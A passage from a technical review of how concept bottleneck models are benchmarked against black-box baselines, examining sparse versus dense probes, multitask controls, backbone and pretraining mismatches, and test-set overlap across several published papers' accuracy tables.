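Only the last bracket contains a concept model. The gap to a sparse probe excludes the other three, while the gap to a fine-tuned network includes them.

### Dense and sparse baselines on five datasets

Oikarinen and colleagues reported both a dense and a sparse baseline for their label-free CBM, so readers can see how the choice of baseline affects the comparison. The CBM's final layer has 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. For the sparse baseline, they fitted a final layer with the same number of non-zero weights directly to the backbone's features. The backbone was CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder for the two CIFAR datasets, a ResNet-18 trained on CUB for CUB itself, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for Places365 and ImageNet.

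The table gives their accuracies in percent and the resulting gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | CBM | Dense standard | Sparse standard | Gap to dense | Gap to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 2.40 | −3.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 4.97 | −6.79 |
| CUB | 74.31 | 76.70 | 75.96 | 2.39 | 1.65 |
| Places365 | 43.68 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 4.88 | −5.22 |
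| ImageNet | 71.95 | 76.13 | 74.35 | 4.18 | 2.40 |

The CBM is less accurate than the dense model on all five datasets, by 3.8 points on average, and makes 9% to 21% more mistakes. Compared with the sparse baseline, the CBM is more accurate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, and by an average of 2.3 points across all five datasets.

The results don't support Oikarinen and colleagues' description of the sparse models' accuracies as comparable to their CBM's, "indicating the CBM does not reduce accuracy". On CUB and ImageNet, the CBM is less accurate than even the sparse baseline, by several times the standard deviation across its own training runs (0.29 and 0.05 points). On the other three datasets it is more accurate than the sparse baseline, but there the sparse baseline is 6 to 12 points less accurate than the dense one. The CBM is 2.4 to 5.0 points less accurate than the dense model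 on all five datasets. It therefore beats the sparse baseline on three of them mostly because the raw features do so badly there when each class may use only about thirty of them.

The three datasets where this happens are also the ones whose backbone had not trained on the task. Places365 and ImageNet are the clearest comparison because they share a ResNet-50. Limiting the number of weights lowers its accuracy by 1.8 points on ImageNet, where it was trained, and by 10.1 points on Places365. Training on ImageNet probably shaped the features so that a linear layer could tell ImageNet's classes apart, with a few features nearly enough for each class. Recognising a Places365 scene such as a kitchen may take small contributions from hundreds of features. Five datasets are too few to be sure, since they also differ in difficulty and number of classes.

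### Whether the baseline should be sparse

The argument for a sparse baseline is that both models then give explanations of the same size. A sparse CBM's explanation for "lemon" lists about thirty weighted concepts, while a dense layer on a ResNet-50 uses 2,048 features for every class. Limiting the number of weights tends to make a linear classifier less accurate, whether or not its inputs are named concepts. An author who compares a sparse CBM with a dense probe could therefore blame the concepts for accuracy lost because of the limit on weights.

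One objection is that the raw features were not trained to be useful a few at a time. Multiplying them all by an invertible matrix R does not hurt a dense probe, because replacing its weights W with WR⁻¹ gives the same predictions. But a sparse probe may become much less accurate, since a class that needed thirty of the old features might need all of the new ones. The sparse baseline's accuracy thus depends on the coordinates in which the backbone stores its information, and there is little reason to expect a backbone trained on another task to use coordinates that suit a sparse probe.

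The two sparse models also differ in how much of the backbone they can use. The concept scores of Oikarinen and colleagues are W_c f(x), where f(x) is the vector of features and W_c is a matrix with no limit on its non-zero entries. The final layer multiplies these scores by a sparse matrix W_F. Apart from a constant, the class totals are

W_F W_c f(x),

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the backbone's features with weight matrix W_F W_c. Almost all the entries of that matrix can be non-zero, so every class can draw on every feature. The sparse baseline has no W_c, and each of its classes really does depend on about thirty features.

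The same formula implies that the concept layer may not restrict the classifier at all when the final layer is dense. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts for 2,048 features. If W_c has full rank, as one would expect of a learned matrix of that shape, then for any weights W there is a W_F such that W_F W_c = W. A dense final layer could therefore copy the standard network exactly, whatever the concepts were named. This model is a bottleneck because the number of weights in its final layer is limited, so a fair comparison should keep that limit.

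A better control would be the counterpart of Koh and colleagues' standard model, which keeps the bottleneck layer but does not tie its units to concepts. It would have an unnamed layer of the same width, followed by a final layer with the same limit on its weights. The dense model is already equivalent to such a control, so no new experiment is necessary. Each class could have its own unit in the unnamed layer to compute the dense model's total for that class, and the final layer would need only one weight per class to pass the total on. All five CBMs have more concepts than classes, so the unnamed layer would always have enough units.

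The gaps of 2.4 to 5.0 points are therefore the better estimates of how much accuracy these CBMs lose by relying on a few named concepts. The sparse comparison is still useful for applications that allow only about thirty inputs per class. At that limit, named concepts were more accurate than raw features on three of the five datasets, and people can read them.

### Concept labels as extra supervision

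A CBM trained on human concepts learns from 112 attribute labels for each CUB photograph as well as from the species label. The attribute labels can help the network pick up details that it would otherwise have to learn from the species label alone.

A network can benefit from attribute labels without a bottleneck, through a second output that predicts the attributes during training and is discarded afterwards. Koh and colleagues' multitask network, trained this way, did better on birds than their standard network. A multitask network is therefore a fairer control than a standard one, because it also learns the concepts and differs from the bottleneck model only in not predicting the label from them.

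*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) includes such a control. The paper's method arranges the concepts in a causal graph and predicts each one from its causes. For example, it might predict bronchitis from smoking, and shortness of breath from bronchitis. The control is a small neural network that takes the same kind of input and has one output for the label and one for each concept, none of which depends on another. All the models have similar capacity.

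In the latest version of the paper, however, the opaque model in the main comparison predicts only the label. The opaque model that also predicts the concepts is in an appendix, which reports accuracy averaged over the label and the concepts. By that measure, it differs from an ordinary CBM with a linear label predictor by less than a point on eight of nine datasets. On the ninth, a simulated hail forecast called Hailfinder, the CBM is 3.7 points more accurate.

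An average like this can hide a large gap in task accuracy. With eight variables, as in the simulated lung-disease dataset, an 8-point difference on the label alone would change the average by one point. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that averaging shrinks the differences in task accuracy. The reported results compare task accuracy with that of a network trained without concept labels, and averaged accuracy with that of a network trained with them. Neither shows how much task accuracy is lost to the bottleneck under equal supervision.

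Changes to the CBM can alter the comparison even when the baseline is well chosen. An early version of the same paper compared a linear CBM with an opaque concept-predicting network on Hailfinder. The CBM averaged 48.7% and the network 65.0%. In the later version, the averages are 70.0% and 66.3%. The versions may average over somewhat different variables, but the network's figure hardly moved, so the most likely explanation is a change in how the CBM was trained.

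Concept labels don't always make a black box more accurate. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024) trained networks without concept labels, then continued training them with an added output for the concepts. The table shows the AUC for the target label, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Dataset | Black box | Black box with concept output | Joint CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
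| Synthetic data | 0.686 | 0.687 | 0.713 |
| Animal photographs | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.988 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | 0.785 | 0.768 | 0.786 |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | 0.789 | 0.785 | 0.765 |

No change from the first column of scores to the next is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. But this was a weak test of concept supervision, because the networks got concept labels only after their main training, and only for the validation images, which make up a fifth of the data. Koh and colleagues' multitask network learned concepts and task labels together from the beginning, which may be why it gained more.

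Another result on CheXpert shows why the baseline should get the same extra training as the CBM. Marcinkevičs and colleagues built a post-hoc CBM on top of the black box, and its AUC for the label was 0.819, against 0.785 for the black box itself. Concepts were probably not the reason, since the post-hoc CBM recognised them worse than a linear probe on the same network (0.597 against 0.665). They also adjusted the later layers of the black box on the validation images so that it would respond to corrected concepts. This network also reached an AUC of 0.819, without a bottleneck. The post-hoc CBM therefore had no advantage over a black box with comparable additional training.

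A multitask network can also be a poor baseline if its training loss puts too much weight on the concepts. De Felice and colleagues describe a loss with a weight of 0.8 on the sum of the concept losses and 0.2 on the label loss, equivalent to λ = 4. If their opaque network used the same weights, its label accuracy may have been lower as a result, which would make the CBM look better. Tuning the black box's concept weight for label accuracy, with zero among the options, avoids this problem. A weight of zero gives the standard network, so the tuned black box can't do worse than that network on the validation data.

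The standard network is still the right comparison for some decisions. A hospital with no concept labels would have to pay radiologists to grade ten features of every knee before it could train a CBM. Its alternative is a network trained on severity grades alone, and any benefit from the extra labels is part of what it would pay for. Once the hospital has the labels, its alternative is a black box that also uses them.

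For CBMs on frozen backbones, a multitask linear probe would predict labels no better than a probe trained on labels alone. The label and the concepts each have their own linear layer on fixed features, so the two tasks share no trainable weights. Concept supervision can help a black-box model predict labels only if the two tasks share something trainable, such as a hidden layer or the backbone.

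### A separate teacher for each backbone

CBM methods often come with different backbones, so a direct comparison of their accuracies is partly a comparison of the backbones. To account for this, Stammer and colleagues evaluate AnyBottle and four other methods, including the label-free CBM, against black-box "teachers". Each teacher is a two-layer neural network trained on the method's own frozen backbone, and the methods are compared by how far each falls short of its teacher. Stammer and colleagues also report the raw accuracies, but warn that a higher one may just reflect a better backbone.

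AnyBottle takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the backbone's features using a large dictionary of units, only a few of which are active at a time. It adds units one by one, each time choosing the one that best explains the remaining difference between the CBM and the teacher, and names them only at the end. The table gives its gaps in balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over classes. Each gap is the teacher's accuracy minus the CBM's, so the signs are the reverse of those in Stammer and colleagues' paper. The last column is for a version that picks units at random.

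| Dataset | AnyBottle | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 easily distinguished classes) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Dogs-10 (dog breeds) | 1.8 ± 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Machines-15 (types of machine) | −0.3 ± 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Flowers-102 (flower species) | −1.1 ± 0.4 | −1.0 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 2.2 ± 0.2 | 11.7 |

The average gap is 0.4 points. On two text datasets, with teachers of the same kind, the gaps are 0.2 points or less. These results support the abstract's claim that AnyBottle stays close to its teachers, but not the introduction's claim that it matches or exceeds them, because it is clearly behind on dog breeds and skin lesions.

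Using a separate teacher for each backbone removes the backbone term from each method's gap, so the gaps compare methods better than raw accuracies do. A two-layer teacher is also, in principle, a more demanding baseline than a linear probe, because it can use combinations of features that a linear layer can't.

The teacher and the CBM still don't receive quite the same information. The backbone produces a separate vector for each patch of the image. The teacher gets the average of these vectors, while the CBM gets each concept's highest score on any patch. If a small spot in the middle of a flower identifies the species, averaging may obscure it, but taking the highest score preserves it. This could explain how a CBM beats its own teacher on Flowers-102. Training a teacher on the individual patches would test this explanation.

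Stammer and colleagues also adapted the concept dictionary to the task. They adjusted the autoencoder on each dataset to preserve the teacher's predictions when translating into dictionary units. Without that step, the gap on skin lesions was 12.4 points instead of 2.2, and on Flowers-102 the CBM was 1.9 points behind its teacher instead of 1.1 ahead. The small gaps are therefore evidence about CBMs with task-adapted dictionaries, and a CBM with a general-purpose dictionary may fall much further behind its teacher.

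On five of the six image datasets, randomly selected units also come within 1.4 points of the teacher, though it usually takes more of them. A small gap on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right concepts. On the sixth dataset, which covers skin lesions, careful selection matters a great deal.

Gaps to different teachers aren't fully comparable either. A one-point gap means 20% more mistakes if the teacher is 95% accurate, but about 3% more if it is 70% accurate. A method with a poor backbone might have a small gap only because its teacher had little useful information to lose.

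In the text experiments, Stammer and colleagues also used a teacher with no training on the task. They gave a small language model the text and read the answer from the probabilities of its next word. When classifying sentences from medical abstracts by their role, this teacher had a balanced accuracy of 27.9%, only slightly better than guessing. AnyBottle reached 43.8%, which is 15.9 points above the teacher but 27.1 points below a linear probe on the full autoencoder dictionary, which reached 70.9%. On news topics, AnyBottle was 0.8 points above the teacher and 17.8 points below the probe.

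The probe shows how much label information was available, although it isn't a pure black box because its inputs are dictionary units. Stammer and colleagues recognise that a weak teacher limits their method. AnyBottle uses the teacher to choose its concepts, so a weak teacher lowers the accuracy of both the baseline and the CBM, and the gap between them can be small even when both are poor. Readers should therefore check the teacher's accuracy before crediting the concepts for a small or negative gap.

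### Frozen features or a fully trained network

A comparison with a teacher trained on frozen features leaves out the accuracy the black box would gain if its backbone were also trained on the task. For a linear probe, this gain is F − D, and adding it to the probe-based gap gives the gap to a fine-tuned network.

In Oikarinen and colleagues' table, the gaps of 2.4 points on CUB and 4.2 points on ImageNet need no correction for fine-tuning. Those backbones had already trained on the task, so the dense standard model is a fully trained network. The CIFAR models use CLIP's frozen encoder, and fine-tuning the baseline would widen their gaps by however much accuracy it added. If it added a hypothetical 5 points on CIFAR-10, the gap would grow from 2.4 to 7.4 points, and about two thirds of it would come from freezing the backbone.

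The gap between a CBM and its dense baseline can therefore measure different things within the same row of a results table. The gap is 2.4 points on both CIFAR-10 and CUB, but the CIFAR-10 figure excludes any accuracy lost by freezing the backbone, while the CUB figure compares the CBM with a network trained end to end on the task.

The larger figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use a post-hoc CBM, because they don't have to freeze the alternative's backbone. It is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by using concepts, since one can fine-tune a CBM's backbone too. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned both the CBM and the baseline in their comparison. One also can't take the correction for fine-tuning from another paper, because its benefit depends on the encoder and the dataset, and may be negative with few training images. The probe and the fine-tuned network therefore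 have to start from the same encoder and train on the same images.

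## Matching the backbone and its pretraining

Changing the encoder can alter accuracy several times more than adding a bottleneck does. Tapli and colleagues provide the fullest measurements. They built CBMs for ImageNet100 on four frozen backbones: the ResNet-50, the Perception Encoder, DINOv2 and Franca. The last two learned from images without labels or captions. On each backbone they trained a linear probe and four CBMs, each using a different vision-language model (CLIP, SigLIP, SAIL or FLAIR) to supply the concept scores. A small network learns to reproduce those scores from the backbone's features, so the finished CBM needs only the backbone.

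The table gives accuracies in percent, with each CBM's gap to the probe on its own backbone in brackets.

| Backbone | Linear probe | CBM with CLIP | CBM with SAIL | CBM with FLAIR | CBM with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30 | 89.16 (2.14) | 85.56 (5.74) | 87.00 (4.30) | 90.12 (1.18) |
| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 92.22 (0.50) | 89.28 (3.44) | 89.68 (3.04) | 91.74 (0.98) |
| Franca | 94.10 | 93.66 (0.44) | 88.40 (5.70) | 90.08 (4.02) | 93.68 (0.42) |
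| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 95.84 (0.72) | 93.56 (3.00) | 93.84 (2.72) | 96.14 (0.42) |

All sixteen CBMs are less accurate than the probe on their own backbone, by 2.4 points on average. Moving the probe from the ResNet-50 to the Perception Encoder adds 5.3 points, which is 4 to 12 times what the bottleneck loses on those two backbones with SigLIP's scores. But a weaker bottleneck can lose slightly more than the change of backbone adds, as with SAIL's scores on the ResNet-50, where the loss is 5.7 points.

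An author could compare any of the four probes with any of the sixteen CBMs. Of these 64 pairings, 48 mix two backbones, and their gaps range from −4.8 to 11.0 points. In 16 of the 48, the CBM is more accurate than the probe, which never happens when the backbones match. The largest such lead is the best Perception Encoder CBM's 4.84 points over the ResNet-50 probe, and it comes entirely from the CBM's backbone.

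The final layer of these CBMs learned from the labels and from the outputs of the probe on the same backbone, an advantage the probes did not have. Without the probe's outputs, the CBM with SAIL's scores on the ResNet-50 reached 82.27%, which widens its gap to the probe from 5.7 to 9.0 points. A shared backbone makes the gap easier to interpret, but the gap can still be large. On Places365, with the same backbone and source of scores, it was 11.9 points with the probe's outputs and 13.7 without them.

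### One table, several backbones

Tapli and colleagues also compare their method, CBM-Suite, with LaBo and the label-free CBM. Here they run CBM-Suite with the best backbone they found for each dataset and copy the other methods' accuracies from the original papers. The table adds the backbones. CLIP ViT-L/14 is a large transformer version of CLIP's image encoder.

| Dataset | CBM-Suite | LaBo | Label-free CBM |
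|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 86.73 (ResNet-18 or Perception Encoder) | 81.00 (CLIP ViT-L/14) | 74.31 (ResNet-18 trained on CUB) |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.50 (Perception Encoder) | 86.82 (CLIP ViT-L/14) | 65.13 (CLIP ResNet-50) |
| Places365 | 54.64 (Perception Encoder) | – | 43.68 (ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet) |
| ImageNet | 81.56 (Perception Encoder) | 83.97 (CLIP ViT-L/14) | 71.95 (ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet) |

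On CIFAR-100, CBM-Suite leads the label-free CBM by 27.4 points. At most 5.0 of those points can come from a better bottleneck, because the label-free CBM was only 5.0 points below the probe on its own backbone. The other 22.4 must come from the Perception Encoder, unless CBM-Suite outperforms its own probe, which it never did on ImageNet100. By the same calculation, the backbone accounts for at least 6.1 of the 11.0 points on Places365 and 5.4 of the 9.6 on ImageNet.

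The CUB result is harder to interpret because the main text lists its backbone as a ResNet-18, while the appendix lists the Perception Encoder. The appendix is probably right. Oikarinen and colleagues' probe on a ResNet-18 trained on CUB reached 76.70%, and a CBM scoring ten points above such a probe would be unlike any result in the ImageNet100 experiment. A better ResNet-18 checkpoint could narrow that difference, so the accuracy alone doesn't establish which backbone was used.

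CBM-Suite's 2.4-point deficit to LaBo on ImageNet may be the most informative comparison. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *V2C-CBM* that a linear probe on LaBo's backbone reaches 83.9%, so LaBo's bottleneck doesn't lower its accuracy there. If a linear probe on CBM-Suite's backbone, the Perception Encoder, does at least as well, CBM-Suite's bottleneck lowers its accuracy by at least 2.3 points. Tapli and colleagues don't report that probe for the full ImageNet.

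These figures show that a CBM built on the Perception Encoder achieves high accuracy, but they are not evidence that CBM-Suite trains a better bottleneck than LaBo or the label-free CBM. An extra row with the linear probe for each backbone would have allowed that comparison.

### A lead that doesn't survive a shared backbone

Some authors acknowledge that their backbone differs from those of the models they compare against. In *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) put a concept layer on CLIP ViT-L/14 and train it with a loss that pushes it to activate only a few concepts for each image. The loss is based on the Gumbel-Softmax distribution, a smooth approximation to picking one item from a list at random. They state that they compare their model with earlier ones "with different backbone models", and list ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50 as the label-free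 CBM's backbones. They still conclude that their sparse CBM is superior to the label-free CBM on three of five datasets.

In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) ran the label-free CBM on CLIP ViT-L/14, which the sparse CBM also uses, so the two can be compared on the same backbone.

| Dataset | Sparse CBM on CLIP ViT-L/14 | Label-free CBM as first published | Label-free CBM on CLIP ViT-L/14 |
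|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.17 | 86.40 | 97.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.88 | 65.13 | 81.98 |
| CUB | 80.02 | 74.31 | 75.44 |
| Places365 | 41.34 | 43.68 | 50.51 |
| ImageNet | 71.61 | 71.95 | 79.70 |

On the shared backbone, the sparse CBM keeps its lead only on CUB and trails the label-free CBM by 6 to 9 points on the other four datasets. The label-free CBM was also at a disadvantage, because Du and colleagues limited it to about thirty non-zero weights per class, while Semenov and colleagues did not limit their final layer this way. The two papers used different concept lists and code, so this is not a controlled test of the Gumbel-Softmax loss, but it does suggest that the published lead on the two CIFAR datasets came from the encoder.

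The baseline of Semenov and colleagues has a subtler mismatch. Their "linear probing" uses the same CLIP encoder as their sparse CBM, but puts the linear layer on top of CLIP's scores for the class names instead of the image features. On CUB, this reduces each photograph to 200 numbers, and the probe reaches 79.29%, 0.7 points below the sparse CBM's 80.02%. A probe that He and colleagues trained on CLIP ViT-L/14's image features reaches 84.5%, about 4.5 points above the sparse CBM.

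The same shortcut should do little harm on ImageNet. Its 1,000 class scores exceed the 768 dimensions of the space in which CLIP compares images and text, so a linear layer can usually recover the whole image vector from the scores. Consistent with this, both probes score 83.9% on ImageNet.

### Three methods on one encoder

He et al. compared LaBo, their own V2C-CBM and a linear probe on ten datasets, using CLIP ViT-L/14 throughout. V2C-CBM takes its concepts from common English words and short combinations such as "black head", rather than from a language model. It keeps the ones that CLIP most often matches to a large set of unlabelled images and, like LaBo, scores them with CLIP.

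*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) used the same datasets plus one more, and the same type of encoder. Its method, PCBM-ReD, approximates CLIP's image vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors and classifies the image from that approximation alone.

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The PCBM-ReD gaps use the probe accuracies from Gong and colleagues' own paper, which are within about a point of the ones shown.

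| Dataset | Linear probe (%) | LaBo | V2C-CBM | PCBM-ReD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 81.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 93.9 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 64.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| CUB | 84.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| HAM10000 (skin tumours) | 82.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Food-101 | 93.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Flowers-102 | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
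| CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | 83.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

On average, LaBo is 1.7 points less accurate than the probe, as in Yang and colleagues' own comparison, and V2C-CBM is 1.3 points less accurate. LaBo trails the probe most on textures, with 76.9% against 81.5%. It also trails on CUB, with 81.9% against 84.5%, but is about level on ImageNet, with 84.0% against 83.9%. He and colleagues present V2C-CBM's ImageNet result as surpassing the black box. The lead is 0.2 points, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09 over three runs, so it may be real, but it is too small to matter in practice.

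PCBM-ReD has the smallest gap, 0.41 points on average over its eleven datasets. It also has the loosest bottleneck. If c₁, c₂, … are CLIP's text vectors for the concepts, the method approximates an image vector I by

Î = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

and applies a linear classifier to Î. With 768 independent concept vectors, Î would equal I exactly, whatever the concepts were, and the CBM would be a linear probe. Gong and colleagues searched for the best number of non-zero weights per image from 650 upwards. Nearly the whole image vector can therefore get through. Their accuracy was already close to its maximum with 300 concepts, so the method doesn't depend on quite so many, but the 0.41 points say little about predicting a label from a short list of readable properties.

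The probe and the CBM in this comparison also use slightly different features. Gong and colleagues copied the probe accuracies from Yang and colleagues, who fitted their probes to CLIP's features before the encoder's last step. That step multiplies the features x by a matrix P to move them into the space shared with text. PCBM-ReD starts from the result, Px.

A linear classifier V on the projected vector Px gives the same predictions as the classifier VP on x. The probe can therefore match any linear classifier on Px, but the reverse may not be possible because the projection reduces the number of dimensions. Some of the 0.41 points may come from the projection rather than the concepts. PCBM-ReD's lead on ImageNet must have another explanation, most likely differences in how the two teams trained their classifiers.

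Gong and colleagues ran a better-matched test without any training. They used CLIP's text vectors for the class names as the classifier, first on the original image vectors and then on versions reconstructed as sums of concepts. Both tests used the same encoder, vector space and classifier weights. Average accuracy was 69.69% with the original vectors and 69.73% with the reconstructed ones, so the reconstruction did not reduce average accuracy.

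### Two encoders and a limit on weights

Du and colleagues measured how the encoder affects CBMs that use few concepts. Their flexible CBM uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to compute a concept's weight for each class from the concept's text vector, so a user can change the list of concepts later. They kept the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per class, at about 30.

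They call the black box "Standard" and describe it as a linear layer on top of the concept layer, which would make it a CBM with no limit on its weights. But its accuracies on CLIP ViT-L/14 are within 0.8 points of those of He and colleagues' linear probes, so it is reasonable to treat it as a linear probe.

| Dataset | Black box on ResNet-50 | Black box on ViT-L/14 | Difference between backbones | Flexible CBM's gap on ResNet-50 | Flexible CBM's gap on ViT-L/14 |
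|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.55 | 98.02 | 9.47 | 2.96 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.19 | 86.99 | 16.80 | 5.42 | 3.36 |
| CUB | 71.00 | 85.22 | 14.22 | 7.54 | 4.70 |
| Places365 | 53.28 | 55.66 | 2.38 | 4.15 | 4.27 |
| ImageNet | 73.14 | 84.11 | 10.97 | 6.80 | 3.49 |

The backbones differ in accuracy by an average of 10.8 points, while the bottleneck lowers it by 5.4 points on the ResNet-50 and 3.3 on ViT-L/14. On Places365, however, the better encoder helps little, and the bottleneck has the larger effect.

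On the four datasets that both papers cover, the flexible CBM's gaps on ViT-L/14 average 3.1 points, compared with 1.1 for LaBo. Du and colleagues found that raising the flexible CBM's limit of about thirty concepts per class to 100, or removing it, improved their model only slightly. The limit therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference, even though V2C-CBM and PCBM-ReD have no comparable limit and also show small gaps. The rest may come from the hypernetwork or from how the models compute concept scores. Sharing an encoder makes each CBM comparable with its own probe, but two CBMs on that encoder may still differ in how much information their bottlenecks preserve.

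### The same architecture with different pretraining

The name "ResNet-50" specifies only a network's architecture, so two ResNet-50s can differ in their pretraining. Oikarinen and colleagues used one trained on ImageNet labels and another, from CLIP, trained on captioned images. Du and colleagues appear to have used CLIP's version throughout, since they list it among their pretrained models. Their black-box accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are within 0.3 points of those Oikarinen and colleagues reported.

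Black boxes with different pretraining also differ in accuracy. The one trained on captions reaches 53.28% on Places365, compared with 48.56% for the one trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the caption-trained network is less accurate, at 73.14% compared with 76.13%.

These differences are large enough to reverse a comparison. The flexible CBM reaches 49.13% on Places365 with its ResNet-50, which appears to beat Oikarinen and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 0.6 points. It is 4.15 points behind the black box that has the same pretraining.

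The name "CLIP ViT-L/14" is ambiguous in the same way. Gong and colleagues took their encoder from OpenCLIP, a software library that offers this architecture with OpenAI's original weights and with weights trained on other collections of captioned images. A reader needs the exact checkpoint name to reproduce a comparison.

### Backbones already trained on the task

For CUB, many authors use a ResNet-18 already trained to classify the dataset's 200 species. Results for the label-free CBM are available on this backbone and two general-purpose ones.

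| Backbone | Black box (%) | Label-free CBM (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 76.70 | 74.31 | 2.39 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 71.00 | 56.91 | 14.09 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 85.22 | 75.44 | 9.78 |

The first row comes from Oikarinen and colleagues. The others come from Du and colleagues, who used the same concepts and a similar number of weights per class. Gong and colleagues report a higher accuracy of 62.40% for the label-free CBM on CLIP's ResNet-50, but the gap is still 9.7 points. The method loses four to six times as much accuracy on general-purpose features as on features trained to separate the species.

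Results from linear probes with few weights per class explain much of this. Limiting the probe's weights lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on the ResNet-18 trained on CUB, 17.7 on CLIP's ResNet-50 and 13.2 on CLIP ViT-L/14. When a backbone is trained on the task, a few of its features are nearly enough to identify each class, as with the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Concept scores computed from such features probably inherit this structure, so even a quite crude concept layer can preserve the information needed to identify the species.

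The 2.4-point gap is a fair estimate for someone adding concepts to an already trained bird classifier. It would mislead someone planning to build a CBM on a general-purpose encoder, where the loss with this method may be closer to ten points.

A task-trained backbone can also distort comparisons between CBMs. Du and colleagues note that some earlier methods used the ResNet-18 trained on CUB for higher accuracy. Their flexible CBM reaches 63.46% on CUB with CLIP's ResNet-50, 10.9 points below the published figure for the label-free CBM. When both methods use CLIP's ResNet-50, the flexible CBM leads by about 6.5 points.

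Training on the task doesn't guarantee the best features, though. The usual ResNet-50 is trained on all of ImageNet's classes, including the hundred in ImageNet100. If Tapli and colleagues used that version, their weakest backbone was the one already trained to recognize those hundred classes.

### Knowledge from a second encoder

Even when the CBM and the probe share a backbone, the CBM often also learns from another network. Du and colleagues trained the concept layer on their ResNet-50 to match scores from CLIP ViT-B/16, which the probe never uses. Their ViT-L/14 models avoid this mismatch because the same CLIP model provides both the features and the scores.

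The choice of second encoder can change accuracy considerably. In the ImageNet100 experiment with the ResNet-50 backbone, replacing SAIL's scores with SigLIP's raised the CBM's accuracy from 85.56% to 90.12%. Two CBM papers with the same backbone could therefore report accuracies several points apart just because they take their scores from different vision-language models.

This help is limited when the scores serve only as training targets. The finished CBM then processes a new image only through the backbone's features, so it can't use any information the backbone has lost. The second encoder can only guide the concept layer towards more useful combinations of those features. In that experiment, none of the four vision-language models raised a CBM's accuracy above that of its own probe.

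A CBM that also runs the second encoder on each new image doesn't have this limit. It has two backbones, so a fair probe would receive the features of both. For a CBM that uses the second encoder only in training, the matching baseline is a multitask network that has a trainable hidden layer and learns the same machine-made scores instead of human concept labels.

CLIP's text encoder also brings in knowledge through the class names. The effect is clearest with very little training data. With one image per class, the linear probe of He and colleagues averages 51.8% and V2C-CBM averages 57.8%. V2C-CBM's label predictor, like LaBo's, starts with weights that connect each class to its concepts. When He and colleagues started it from random weights instead, V2C-CBM's average fell to 50.4%, below the probe's.

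Class names can also be used to choose the concepts. With one image per class on Flowers-102, V2C-CBM reached 88.4% accuracy when it chose concepts using class names and 77.2% when it used the training images.

A black-box model can also use class names. On the ten datasets that the two papers share, the CLIP classifier of Gong and colleagues averages 69.1% using class names and no training images. That is 11 points more than V2C-CBM achieves with one image per class. The CBM's lead over the probe therefore reflects its use of class names, which the probe doesn't have.

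V2C-CBM has a further advantage at every training-set size because it selects its concepts using up to 200,000 unlabelled images from ImageNet. Increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 200,000 raised its accuracy from 80.3% to 83.0% on CUB and from 73.1% to 78.0% on textures. With only 1,000 images, the gap to the probe on textures would have been 8.4 points. An ordinary linear probe cannot use unlabelled images, so a strict comparison would need a black box trained with a method that can.

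### Test images in the pretraining data

Pretraining can also give a backbone an unfair advantage if the pretraining data included the test images. Caltech warns that CUB overlaps with ImageNet, and this warning applies to every ImageNet-trained backbone in these comparisons, including the Inception-v3 of Koh and colleagues. A network may represent a bird photograph from its training data more distinctly than a new photograph, even if the ImageNet label was not the CUB species.

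The effect on the accuracy gap depends on whether the CBM and the black box share a backbone. If they do, both benefit, and much of the advantage should cancel. Some may remain, because a dense probe may use details of a familiar photograph that the concept scores don't capture. If only one model has an ImageNet-trained backbone, the whole advantage becomes part of the backbone term.

CUB's standard test set has 5,794 images, so every 58 that also appear in the pretraining data can change a model's accuracy by at most about one point. An author with a list of these duplicates can remove them and recompute both accuracies from saved predictions, without retraining. Researchers can do this for ImageNet because its images are available to them. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so nobody outside the company can make the same check for CLIP, the encoder that most recent CBMs use.

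## Tuning budgets, data handling and copied numbers

Two models built on the same checkpoint can still differ in accuracy because one was tuned more than the other. Researchers usually train a network several times with different learning rates and other settings, keep the run with the best score on a validation set (images held back from training for this purpose), and report that run's accuracy on the test images. The more settings they try, the better the chosen run tends to be.

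### The best of n attempts

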